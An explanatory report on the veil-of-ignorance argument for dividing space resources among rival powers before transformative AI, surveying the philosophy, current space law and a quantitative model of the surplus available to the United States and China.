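# The veil-of-ignorance argument for agreeing on shares of space resources before transformative AI

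## The argument and the ideas behind it

Defenders of the veil-of-ignorance argument hold that governments should agree on how to divide space resources now, while no one knows who will lead an AI-driven expansion into space. They argue that states and companies will accept a fair division only while each of them might still be left behind, because a clear leader would have little reason to share what it could take alone.

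Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Off-world resources are the energy, materials and locations beyond Earth, from lunar ice and asteroids to sunlight and other star systems. A share agreement is a deal made in advance on how to divide those resources or the gains from them. It could draw borders on the Moon, for example, or give each party a percentage of the income.

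A self-interested state would sign such a deal out of risk aversion, which is the preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average. Risk aversion arises when each additional unit is worth less than the one before. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the United States and China should each prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources after superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans) to a 20% chance of holding all of it.

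Suppose a state faces even odds of getting everything or nothing, and values a guaranteed fifth of the total exactly as much as that gamble. Economists call that fifth the state's certainty equivalent. Two rivals with the same attitude could each take a fifth and still have three-fifths left to divide between them. Economists call this remainder the surplus, meaning the joint gain from making a deal. Once one rival is sure of winning, its certainty equivalent rises to the whole and the surplus falls to zero.

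### Why resources beyond Earth could matter soon

The case for urgency depends on energy production growing much faster than 2% a year. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, humanity produces energy equivalent to roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. At 2% annual growth, production would take about 465 years to match all of that sunlight, so nobody would need to plan for it now.

That growth would begin with an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research and, through it, technology in general. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in March 2025 that AI research effort, once it matched the human total, would keep growing at least 25-fold a year on current trends. In their conservative scenario, where power shortages stop the growth of training runs and AI does not accelerate its own improvement, it would grow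 fivefold a year. In their simple model, research effort would have to double only about once a year to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. They acknowledge that physical experiments and laboratory equipment would slow progress, but still think such a decade is more likely than not. These estimates are extrapolations and depend on AI reaching parity with human researchers.

Expanding industry into space would take more than abundant research. Today the supply of human labour limits how fast factories can multiply. If AI and dexterous robots could do almost all of that work, factories could build more factories, along with the power plants and chips to run them, and output might double every few years or even every few months. After about thirteen doublings from today's level, energy use would equal all the sunlight falling on Earth. Heat would become a problem before then,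 which would be a strong reason to move growing industry off the planet. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, fusion plants producing half as much power as that sunlight would warm Earth by tens of degrees.

Far more resources lie beyond Earth. The same paper puts Earth's share of the Sun's output at around two parts in a billion, though simple geometry gives a smaller share of about one part in two billion. Materials that are relatively scarce on Earth are far more abundant in asteroids, the Moon and the other planets.

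Whoever got to space resources first might keep the lead for good. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation with Russia, which grew from a modest tsardom in the mid-1500s to an empire 50 times the size by 1900, partly through better military technology. Modern Russia, they note, owes much of its power to that inherited land. In space, a state or company could do something similar without fighting anyone or making anyone poorer in absolute terms. It would outgrow the rest until it held a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take what it wants against all others. An episode of ForeCast, the interview podcast of Forethought, which published the paper, covers more mundane advantages of moving early, including scarce orbital slots, more chances to iterate, space robotics, and material that doesn't have to be launched from Earth.

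Beyond the solar system, an early lead could become permanent. Accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think a settled star system would be comparatively easy to defend, in which case the first allocation of stars would be final.

The order of events is uncertain, though. In the comments on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader guessed that Earth has room for so many orders of magnitude of growth that somebody would gain a decisive strategic advantage without going to space. According to another comment, whoever first starts a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun, would have a high chance of gaining such an advantage, unless AI has already decided the matter. Both are guesses, but if the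 contest ends on Earth, a promise about asteroids is worth little unless the share agreement also restrains what the winner does on Earth.

### Ignorance and uncertainty

The argument takes its name from moral philosophy. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi asked how a person would rank societies if he had an equal chance of occupying anyone's position in them. Harsanyi argued that a rational person would maximise expected utility. If a society has n positions with utilities u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, the person's expected utility is the average, (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n, so he picks the society with the highest average utility.

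John Rawls made the device famous as the "veil of ignorance" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His choosers know less than Harsanyi's. They do not know their class, talents or values, and they have no odds, so they cannot base their choice on an average. Rawls argued that they would guard against the worst outcome. They would first secure equal basic liberties and fair opportunity, then allow inequalities only where these improve the position of the worst off.

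An invented example shows how the two can differ. Two powers will expand into space, one as leader and one as follower, and they can choose among three rules. The numbers represent welfare in arbitrary units.

| Rule | Leader | Follower | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Shares with a bonus for the leader | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The bonus raises the total because it rewards the effort of reaching the resources. Harsanyi's chooser picks the bonus rule because its average, 60, is the highest. Rawls's chooser picks equal shares because the worse-off power gets 50 under that rule and less under either alternative.

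Both of these veils are imaginary. People only pretend to be ignorant in order to find out which rule is fair. A power that already leads can agree that equal shares are fair and still refuse them.

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock started from people who know who they are. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), they asked why self-interested individuals would ever agree on a constitution. They answered that a constitution governs a long run of decisions that nobody can foresee. A voter cannot tell whether she will be in the majority or the minority on a vote twenty years away, so she has a selfish reason to want rules that are tolerable from either side. In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan wrote of a "veil of uncertainty" that thickens the more general a rule is and the longer it will last, because people find it harder to predict how the rule will affect them.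 A farmer knows roughly what a one-year tariff on wheat will do to his income, but he has much less idea what a fifty-year procedure for setting tariffs will do.

Uncertainty of this kind comes in degrees. In the example, let p be the chance that a power gives itself of becoming the leader. First come, first served is then worth 100p to it, the bonus rule 40 + 40p, and equal shares 50. At even odds these come to 50, 60 and 50, so both powers choose the bonus rule without any appeal to fairness. If they agree on the odds, they go on choosing it as long as each one's chance lies between one third and two thirds. At 90%, first come, first served is worth 90 to the likely leader against 76 for the bonus rule, and it walks away. (With more rules on the table, a more lopsided split might still tempt it.)

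The argument about space takes its name from Rawls's veil of ignorance but depends on Buchanan's veil of uncertainty. The two are easy to confuse. RAND's *Outer Space and the Veil of Ignorance* (2022), for example, introduces the idea to space regulation through Rawls, whose choosers must agree to rules before knowing how the rules will apply to them. Rawls's veil can be used to test whether an agreement is fair even if everyone knows who will lead. Predicting that governments will sign, however, requires that they really are unsure who will lead and act on that uncertainty, which could turn out to be false.

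The switch also has a moral drawback. Behind Rawls's veil, every position counts, including that of a small country with no space programme. But in an actual negotiation, the strong contenders insure themselves against losing to one another, and a country that had no chance of leading has little to offer in exchange.

### The law in late 2026

No international rule now in force sets shares of space resources. Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars "national appropriation" of outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. A state therefore cannot annex the Moon, but no court has had to decide whether filling the most useful orbits around the Sun with solar collectors would count as appropriation by use.

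Article I of the treaty also requires states to explore and use space for the benefit and in the interests of all countries. A sharing rule could be built on this obligation, but governments disagree about what it demands. Deplano (2023), in *Inclusive Space Law*, identified three strands of state practice, each based on a different understanding of the obligation. The Moon Agreement of 1979 goes further and calls for an "equitable sharing" of benefits, but it doesn't set any shares, and the United States, Russia and China have not joined it.

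National laws fill part of the gap with what amounts to a rule of capture, under which a firm's share is whatever it extracts. A 2015 act of Congress entitles American citizens and companies to own and sell the space resources they obtain, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. At the 2025 session of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, some governments argued that such laws breach Article II while others defended them, according to the National Space Society's *COPUOS 2025 Report* (2025).

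The United States and seven partners launched the Artemis Accords in 2020. Signatories affirm that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation, and they agree to coordinate through safety zones around their operations. The accords are political commitments without legal force and contain no quotas. More than 60 countries had joined by February 2026, according to *UAE Leads International Expert Group on Space Situational Awareness* (2026), a report by the Emirati news agency WAM. China and Russia have not joined.

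China issued a position paper on 23 October 2026. The text, in Global Times' *China's Position on Strengthening Outer Space Governance* (2026), describes the existing legal regime as increasingly lagging behind and lists "openness and shared benefit" first among its principles. Under that heading, China asks for public goods, joint research and training for developing countries, all of which a state could provide while keeping everything it mined.

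A working group of the UN committee, open to all the committee's member states, is trying to write common principles. Its five-year plan, set out on the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs page *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, ends in 2027 with recommendations for the committee and perhaps the General Assembly to adopt. The plan lists benefit-sharing only as a possible subject for further work. In April 2026 the group's chair, Steven Freeland, told delegates that they would receive a consolidated draft by early September and that the group sought consensus by 2027, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Outer Space* series.

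The drafts show how far off a division of resources is. Freeland and Ahmed's *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (July 2025) separates the provisions on which the group had a common understanding from those on which it had none. The first set includes the ban on appropriation. The second includes a sentence under which extraction would not inherently count as appropriation, which was still in dispute in the October draft, as Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) noted. It also includes a clause that would allow but not require states to develop rules on equitable sharing later.

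The July draft also contains a phrase that would exclude satellite orbits and solar energy from its definition of space resources, though the phrase is in square brackets, which mark wording still open to negotiation. If it stays, the principles would cover lunar ice and asteroid metal but not sunlight, which MacAskill and Moorhouse use for their most striking measure of the resources beyond Earth.

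## The case for agreeing while the leader is unknown

In its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

1. Two or more contenders might lead an AI-driven expansion into space, and none of them knows which one will.
2. Each contender would rather have a secure share of the right size than gamble on getting everything.
3. The uncertainty will end, because the race will eventually produce a leader.
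4. Once it ends, the leader will have no selfish reason to share.
5. A share agreement signed beforehand would still bind the leader afterwards.

If all five are true, self-interest can produce an agreement on shares only before a leader emerges. Treaties take years to negotiate, so the contenders should start now.

House insurance works in a similar way. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract while nobody knows whether lightning will strike the house, but no insurer will sell one after it has struck. Moorhouse draws this comparison in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), which applies the argument to the United States and China. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Moorhouse argues that some deals depend on ignorance, so rivals must make them early or never. This is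 a reply to the many people who want to put off lasting decisions about the future until humanity is better informed.

### What has to be true

Both powers can gain from agreeing on shares as long as at least one of them dislikes risk. The odds do not have to be even, provided the favourite takes its chance of losing seriously. Suppose the prize is 100 units and each power has an even chance of winning it. A power that is indifferent to risk would accept any sure share above 50. If its rival would accept any sure share above 20, an agreement can give each power its minimum and leave 30 units to divide between them.

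Most people would probably prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble on getting everything. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, suggest that most would much rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. This is a guess about individuals, and a government that measures itself against its rivals may choose differently. The gamble would also look better if extra resources lost their appeal more slowly in the future. That could happen because, as *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), points out, resources might one day buy people more time instead of entertainments they have no time for.

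The claim that a leader would have no selfish reason to share is easier to accept. In the discussion under the summary, one reader predicted that everyone would endorse sharing before superintelligence arrived, and that whoever gained an advantage would then keep it. But a leader may not be entirely selfish. Bostrom and his co-authors imagine a state so rich that 0.1% of its output would give everyone an excellent quality of life. Even a slightly generous leader might give that much. Without a share agreement, the losers might live well, but they would depend on the leader's charity and have no power of their own.

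The premise about binding the leader is the hardest to defend because, if the previous premise is right and the leader has no selfish reason to share, it has no selfish reason to keep its word either. No court can compel a superpower that has outgrown all the others, as a court can compel an insurer to pay after a fire. Forethought's essay discusses several remedies. The contenders could expand in step, so that neither ever becomes able to take everything, or they could hand enforcement to AI systems that both sides have inspected. Moorhouse is unsure whether any of this would work, though "more hopeful than not". If the contenders do expand in step, no leader emerges, so the agreement works by preventing anyone from taking all the resources, not by dividing them after someone has won.

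### How the argument developed

Writers on AI made the claim about timing before RAND's commentators applied it to space mining. According to *Superintelligence 28*, Bostrom thought in 2014 that developers should begin collaborating early, while they did not know who would benefit most. He also saw that this would be difficult, because few people would regard the project as important at that stage. He suggested they might start by promoting a "common good principle", under which developers would build superintelligence solely to benefit everyone and would follow moral ideals that most people accept. The principle assigns no shares, so developers could easily endorse it and later reinterpret it.

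Bostrom's difficulty also applies to space. Governments will not bargain seriously over sunlight and asteroids until they believe the prize is real, and the evidence that convinces them may also show who is ahead. Their chance to agree comes after they are convinced but before the leader is known, and that period could be short.

Bostrom and colleagues gave the full insurance argument in a paper they first drafted in 2016. They wrote that nobody is sure who will create advanced AI, or when or where, although some places are less likely than others. They argued that most actors are averse to risk, so a scheme that redistributed some of the gains would generally benefit them. They also wanted institutions to stay stable enough for actors to trade "behind the current veil of ignorance". The paper covers the wealth from superintelligence in general, including the resources that self-replicating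 spacecraft could reach.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) gives a different reason to agree early. It proposes that AI companies promise to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. Firms would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits, because a promise about an unlikely event has a low expected cost. In the paper's example, a firm has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, in which case it would owe about $488 billion annually. The paper puts the expected cost at about $650 million in present money, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015, though the standard formula gives a figure nearer $1 billion from the same inputs. For a firm with a 10% chance of the same windfall in ten years, that formula gives an expected cost of nearly $190 billion, so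 the pledge becomes expensive long before any firm is certain of winning.

Signing the clause doesn't insure a firm against losing the race, because the money would go to humanity at large and a losing firm would have no special claim to it. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), the full report on the proposal, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues expected firms to sign for goodwill, easier recruitment and protection from hostile governments. The clause could still change the race. In the formal model of *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), firms that have all pledged part of their winnings compete for a smaller prize.

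American corporate law gives firms a further reason to sign early. As O'Keefe and colleagues explain, courts judge a company's gift by its expected cost when the directors approved it. They compare the windfall clause with the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had valued the company at only $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion. If anyone had known that at the time, they would have been absurd pay for the head of such a small company. Likewise, directors who already expected a windfall would struggle to justify promising to give it away.

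Douglas Ligor and Luke Matthews made this case about space in a 2022 RAND commentary that doesn't mention AI. They imagine a baseball game in which the teams still haven't agreed on what counts as a home run when a batter hits the ball into the foul pole. By then each team knows which answer it wants, so neither can judge fairly.

Their example of orbital debris shows the effect of ignorance more clearly. Countries will not agree to pay for cleanup in proportion to the debris they have already produced, because each knows what its bill would be. But they might accept a tax or liability rule based on future debris, since nobody knows who will produce the most. They see mining as similar. Few near-Earth asteroids contain valuable minerals, so there will be few winners, and no one yet knows who they will be. Once a company has set up a mine, it will have too much at stake to accept a neutral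 rule.

The baseball comparison makes agreement look easier than it would be in an AI race. Both teams will hit the foul pole over a season, so a neutral rule disadvantages neither on average, and even a team that is indifferent to risk would accept it. An intelligence explosion happens only once, so the loser gets no later chance to benefit from the same rule. A contender can gain from a deal only if it or its rival dislikes risk.

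MacAskill and Moorhouse applied the argument to rivalry over superintelligence in 2025. They were answering sceptics who would work only on making AI do what people intend and leave every other problem to superintelligence. They replied that some opportunities will have closed by then, including those that exist only while nobody knows who will hold power. "In principle at least", the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it won the race. The short passage does not mention dividing space. They also made the same point about politics within a country. Almost all Americans might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government, but people who come to expect that kind of power will resist restrictions on it.

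In a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Moorhouse turned that promise into a division of resources between the United States and China. The two powers would fix their shares while neither knew which of them would otherwise gain a decisive strategic advantage, and would install automated systems to monitor and enforce the deal. He assumes that both are averse to risk, understand that one of them will win everything without a deal, and agree on each side's odds of winning. Of the early deals he considers, he thinks those between major powers are the most promising but the hardest to achieve.

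### Insurance and fairness

The argument has a selfish version and a moral one, and defenders often move between the two. In the selfish version, contenders sign because a secure share is worth more to them than a gamble. In the moral version, rules that people choose without knowing their own position are fairer, so governments ought to adopt them. The two versions can diverge widely, as in an invented case where countries A and B each have an even chance of winning 90 units and country C has no chance.

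| Arrangement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 90 or 0 | 0 or 90 | 0 |
| Deal between the contenders | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Equal shares for all | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Suppose every country is averse to risk and values an amount at its square root. The race is worth the same to A and to B as a sure 22.5 units, so both gain from a deal that gives them 45 each and C nothing. But a chooser who might turn out to be any of the three countries would prefer equal shares, which have an average value of about 5.5, compared with 4.5 under that deal.

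A and B would also be better off with 30 units each than with the race, but selfishness alone gives them no reason to choose this fair division over 45 each. They might include C out of conscience, or because C controls a launch site, a chip factory or a vote that they need.

C's moral claim could hold even if everyone knew who was going to win. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If building superintelligence could kill everyone, she bears part of the risk without having consented, so fairness requires that she share in the benefit if things go well.

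Some writers combine the two versions by arguing that real uncertainty leads self-interested negotiators to write fairer rules. O'Keefe and colleagues want firms and governments to renegotiate the social contract while economic circumstances are "calm", before some actors become much richer and others resentful. They also want firms to make small payments early, so that people can settle the procedures for distributing money on their merits while little is at stake. In the appendix to his essay for Forethought, Moorhouse argues that the more equally ignorant the parties are, the more closely their agreement will resemble one that maximises everyone's welfare. Once the parties know their positions, the terms depend more on what each could get by walking away.

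The argument works only for parties that are actually uncertain about whether they will lead. A, B and C all know that C will not lead. A and B don't know which of them will, and that uncertainty gives them a reason to be fair to each other but not to C.

The same reasoning can apply to individuals. A well-paid professional who cannot tell whether AI will make her rich or unemployable has a selfish reason to support a generous safety net. Similarly, a leading country that might lose its position has a reason to treat weaker countries well. But uncertainty about where one will end up does not make every position equally likely. People who own a great deal of capital may expect to stay near the top whatever happens, and the less they fear losing that position, the less they will pay for a safety net.

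In their RAND commentary, Ligor and Matthews use both versions and add a third kind of reason. Their profit-sharing rule would give poorer countries a stake in what others mine, after the miners had recovered their costs. Richer states would get limited rights to their mining sites, predictable costs and a lower risk of conflict, which would be useful even to a state certain to come first.

### Why people outside the race might want a deal

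Someone who doesn't care which power comes out ahead may still want the powers to agree on shares. Moorhouse's essay for Forethought gives two main reasons, and the first is that power would be less concentrated. A single autocrat who controlled everything could impose his narrow values, and nobody could leave for somewhere better. With even two systems, people could compare them, and the two might compete in healthy ways.

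The second reason is moral diversity. People who are unsure which values are right should hesitate to stake the whole future on one set of them. If several sets survive, the people who hold them can engage in moral trade, with each side giving way on what it cares about less in return for concessions on what it cares about more. One group might want a few star systems left untouched, while another wants to fill as many as possible with happy people. Both could get most of what they want, which would be impossible if either had lost everything.

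These are good reasons to prefer two powers to one, but power would still be highly concentrated. Two autocracies could divide space resources between them and agree to return each other's dissidents. Moral trade also requires peace, and a long stand-off between two armed blocs might be more dangerous than a single government. Anyone confident that one contender would use the resources far better than the other has less reason to want a guaranteed share for both.

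Moorhouse argues that early deals improve the prospects of everyone who signs and leave nobody else worse off. Whether third countries end up worse off depends on what would have happened without the deal. They lose nothing if one power would otherwise have taken everything. But they could lose a great deal if the two contenders shut them out of resources they would have gained through open competition or a wider treaty. In the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas, Spain and Portugal divided the lands beyond Europe between themselves before either had seen most of them, and without consulting the people who lived there.

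### The price of deciding early

Agreeing before the leader is known also means agreeing before much else is known, which Moorhouse treats as the main objection to early deals. The worry is that the parties will later realize that they reasoned poorly even given what they knew. This differs from the regret someone may feel after buying insurance, which doesn't show that buying it was a mistake. For example, a government might sign away resources because it could not imagine wanting them, and later think of many uses for them.

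His example is Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became enormously rich. Everyone received an equal voucher, but some people were much better able to judge its value. A country with few space scientists could likewise sell a claim on asteroids for far less than it is worth.

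Moorhouse's essay for Forethought proposes several safeguards. The parties could agree to cancel a deal if a future AI system they both trusted judged it ill-conceived. Society could also limit how much anyone may stake, perhaps to 10% of their eventual claim. States that adopted such a limit would have less regret but also less insurance, since each would still risk losing the other 90%.

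## What two rivals gain by fixing shares early: the model and its numbers

How much two rivals gain from an early deal depends on how likely each is to win and how strongly each dislikes risk. In the appendix to his essay for Forethought, Moorhouse calculates this gain for the United States and China. In his model, each country controls 10 units of resources today. If they race without agreeing on shares, the winner ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1.

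Both powers care about the order of magnitude of what they control. Moorhouse sets the value a power places on r units, its utility, at log₁₀(r), so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The winner ends up with a utility of 4 and the loser with 0.

### From the odds to the surplus

Let p be the chance that the United States wins, and suppose both sides agree on p. The United States' expected utility from racing is then p × 4 + (1 − p) × 0 = 4p. Setting log₁₀(r) equal to 4p gives its certainty equivalent, 10^(4p) units. China wins with probability 1 − p, so its certainty equivalent is 10^(4(1 − p)) units.

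At even odds, both come to 10², or 100 units. Each power would get about 5,000 units on average by racing, yet each would give up the race for anything over 100. A deal has 10,000 units to divide and needs only 200 of them to satisfy both sides. The other 9,800 are the surplus, and the general formula is:

Surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

Moorhouse calculates the surplus for four values of p. The minimum each side would accept follows from the same formulas.

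| US chance of winning | Least the US accepts | Least China accepts | Surplus as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 98.0% |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60.2% |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 36.9% |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 8.8% |

The surplus from an agreement falls slowly at first and then steeply as one rival becomes more likely to win. Even a rival with a 90% chance of winning has a good selfish reason to sign, because a 10% chance of losing nearly everything matters a lot to a power that values each tenfold increase in resources about equally.

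An equal split survives surprisingly long. Half the total has a utility of log₁₀(5,000), or about 3.7, which is 92.5% of the winner's 4. The United States therefore prefers half to the race as long as its chance of winning is below 92.5%. The same holds for China, so both accept equal shares when p is between about 0.08 and 0.92. Outside that range they can still agree, but only on a lopsided division. At 99%, the United States would demand at least 91% of the total, and China would settle for anything above about 0.01%. (Strictly, the last possible deal disappears when p passes about 0.99999, because the loser's single unit comes on top of the 10,000. Nobody could estimate the odds that finely.)

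These large surpluses come partly from the huge gap between winning and losing. Moorhouse also gives a milder example, in which one party will get 100 units and the other 25, with even odds of either outcome. Each party's utility is the square root of the units it holds. Pooling guarantees each party 62.5 units, while each values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 56.25, so the combined surplus is 12.5 units, only a tenth of the total.

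A power has less reason to insure itself if it could lose the race and still live comfortably. Under log utility, if the loser kept the 10 units it has today, a favourite would accept half only if its chance of winning were at most 90%. If the loser kept 1,000 units, that limit would drop to 70%. These two figures are new calculations based on Moorhouse's set-up.

### Why the surplus shrinks with time

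Moorhouse also argues that the two powers should expect the surplus to shrink, whatever the odds are today. His proof has three steps.

First, p is a martingale, which means that today's p is the best guess of tomorrow's. If both powers knew that next year's news would favour the United States, they would already have raised their estimate. News can still move p in either direction, but the possible rises and falls average out to zero.

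The surplus is concave in p, so its graph bends downward everywhere. From any given p, a move towards even odds adds less to the surplus than an equal move away from them subtracts. Moorhouse confirms the concavity with the second derivative, −16 (ln 10)² × (10^(4p) + 10^(4(1 − p))), which is negative for every p.

The last step combines the two with Jensen's inequality, by which a concave function's average over several possible values of p cannot be higher than its value at the average p. Since the average of tomorrow's p is today's p, the expected surplus tomorrow cannot exceed the surplus today.

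Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning, which makes the surplus 84% of the total. Over the next year, news will move that chance to either 65% or 95%, with equal probability. The surplus will then be either 96% or 37%, which averages 66%. The two powers should expect to lose 18 percentage points of surplus, even though the average chance of a US win stays at 80%.

The proof holds for any risk-averse power, not only one with logarithmic utility. Such a power's certainty equivalent rises faster and faster as its chance of winning improves, which makes the surplus concave.

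### What a delay would cost

The surplus on a given date measures how much better a deal is than a race. Although it shrinks over time, a late deal still divides all 10,000 units, so the decline does not measure what the powers lose by signing later.

Two powers that have even odds and always divide the surplus equally would each get 5,000 units if they signed today. (The figures here and in the next table extend Moorhouse's model and are not his.) If they waited until one of them had become a 90% favourite, the favourite would get about 6,989 units and the other 3,011. Neither knows today which it would be, so with log utility, waiting is worth the same to each as a guaranteed 4,587 units, about 8% less than signing today. If they never signed, each would be left with a gamble worth only 100 units.

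By Moorhouse's numbers, the two powers could sign at almost any time before the outcome was certain. Waiting would mean worse terms for whichever had fallen behind, so under the model they have a reason to prefer an earlier deal.

A sudden end to the race would change this. Suppose the odds stay even, but there is a one-in-ten chance that a breakthrough settles the contest before the powers sign. The prospect of signing later is then worth about 3,380 units to each, about a third less than the 5,000 they could have today. The risk of missing the deal altogether is a much stronger reason to sign early than the gradual change in the odds.

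### Who would rather wait

Moorhouse finds that if the two powers divide the surplus by a fixed rule, such as half each, the weaker side wants to sign early, even though its luck might turn if it waited. The stronger side has reason to hold out.

Delay raises the average certainty equivalent of both sides, since each might receive good news. But the underdog's is so small that even a fourfold rise adds little to its share, while it bears half of any reduction in the surplus. The favourite bears the same loss, but its certainty equivalent rises by a much larger amount.

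The earlier example, in which the United States starts at 80% and moves to 65% or 95%, shows the conflict. The powers again divide the surplus equally.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Sign today | 5,789 | 4,211 |
| Sign later, after a fall to 65% | 5,186 | 4,814 |
| Sign later, after a rise to 95% | 8,154 | 1,846 |
| Sure amount worth as much as waiting | 6,503 | 2,981 |

The United States would rather wait than take 5,789 units now, while China would much rather sign. But the sure amounts in the bottom row, which each country values as much as waiting, add up to only 9,484 of the 10,000 units, leaving 516 to bargain over. China could offer the United States 6,700 units today and keep 3,300, and both would prefer this to waiting.

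Side payments could still produce an early deal. Moorhouse relies on the Coase theorem, the idea that parties who can bargain freely will take any available joint gain. China could agree to a larger American share of future resources or give the United States something it wants now.

The bargain could easily fail, though. In this example, signing early gains the powers about 5% of the total, and a modest disagreement about the odds or a small doubt about the other side's compliance could cancel that gain.

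### Other attitudes to risk

The results so far assume log utility. Economists often describe attitudes to risk with relative risk aversion, a number that measures how quickly extra resources lose value. At 1.4, for instance, having 1% more resources reduces the value of another unit by about 1.4%. The number is 0 for a power that values every unit equally, 0.5 for square-root utility and 1 for log utility.

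The next table applies these attitudes to Moorhouse's prizes of 10,000 units and 1 unit. The log row comes from his essay, and the other figures are this report's own calculations.

| Utility | Highest chance of winning at which a power accepts half | Surplus at even odds | Surplus with a 90% favourite | Surplus with a 99% favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (risk aversion 0) | 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
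| Square root (0.5) | 0.70 | 49% | 18% | 2% |
| Log (1) | 0.92 | 98% | 60% | 9% |
| Risk aversion of 1.4 | 0.99 | 99.9% | 98% | 56% |

With linear utility, each power's certainty equivalent at even odds is 5,000 units, which leaves no surplus and no reason to hurry.

At the other extreme, when the powers have a risk aversion of 1.4, the surplus from a deal is still more than half the total even when one of them is 99% sure to win. They would probably agree sooner or later, but they could wait for most of the race and still gain a lot. Stressing how much states dislike risk therefore helps defenders of the argument show that agreement is easy, but weakens their case that states should agree while the leader is unknown. Early changes in the odds affect the surplus most when risk aversion is moderate, as in the square-root row.

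*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of preferring a sure 20% to a 20% chance of everything. Anyone even slightly risk-averse would share that preference, so the example doesn't show how risk-averse states are. The gamble is worth about 4% of the total with square-root utility, and only 0.06% with log utility. A reader can therefore accept the example and still doubt that a state with a 90% chance of winning would settle for half.

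The two powers might also value resources differently. If the United States valued them linearly and China had log utility, the surplus would be 49% at even odds and 10% if the United States had a 90% chance of winning. They could still make a deal, but the United States would never accept less than its expected winnings, so it would reject an even split whenever it was more likely than not to win.

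### How states and firms value very large shares

Moorhouse's log utility is an assumption about governments, and there is little direct evidence to test it. The 1.4 in the table comes from a different setting. In a footnote on why people become more cautious as they get richer, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* states that people's relative risk aversion is usually above 1 and takes the 1.4 from Circular A-4, the US government's guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations.

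That guidance is no longer in force. A 2025 executive order, the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, told the budget director to revoke the November 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version. The economist Joseph Cordes, who had reviewed a draft of the 2023 circular for the government, dates its withdrawal to January 2025, before MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper appeared (Cordes 2026, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*). In April 2025 the budget director also revoked a companion circular on other federal programmes, which had used the same figure (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

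The number was withdrawn because of an order about deregulation, so the withdrawal is not evidence that it was wrong. The larger problem is that the number was meant for comparing benefits to richer and poorer households, and it may be a poor guide to a government whose resources could grow a thousandfold. On the household scale, an extra dollar for a household with twice the median income counts for about 38 cents. Equitable Growth (2025) describes the underlying utility function as a simple and very common model of how income affects utility.

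Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970) that a government can almost ignore the risk of a public project, because it spreads the gain or loss over so many taxpayers that each one barely notices. If states reasoned this way about space resources, their utility would be close to linear and the surplus would almost vanish. But the argument works only for projects small compared with national income. In a race for nearly everything, all the citizens of a country would win or lose together, so spreading the risk among them would not reduce it.

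An investor who owns stock in every leading AI company doesn't much mind which one wins, because her portfolio already works like a share agreement. She might want each company to gamble. Managers have more to lose, since their jobs and reputations depend on one firm.

In *Decision Analysis: Practice and Promise* (1988), Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, reported that "risk tolerance" in three large companies was about 6% of annual sales. Roughly, this means that a company would barely accept an even chance of gaining that sum or losing half of it. Executives this careful with ordinary investments might also welcome a secure share of a much larger prize.

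But we can't simply scale up Howard's figures. The utility function behind them has a ceiling, so a firm that followed it would trade an even chance of unlimited wealth for a sure payment of about 4% of its annual sales. It's hard to imagine a board doing that. People's choices about drilling a well or building a factory reveal little about how they would choose if the prize were most of the resources within reach.

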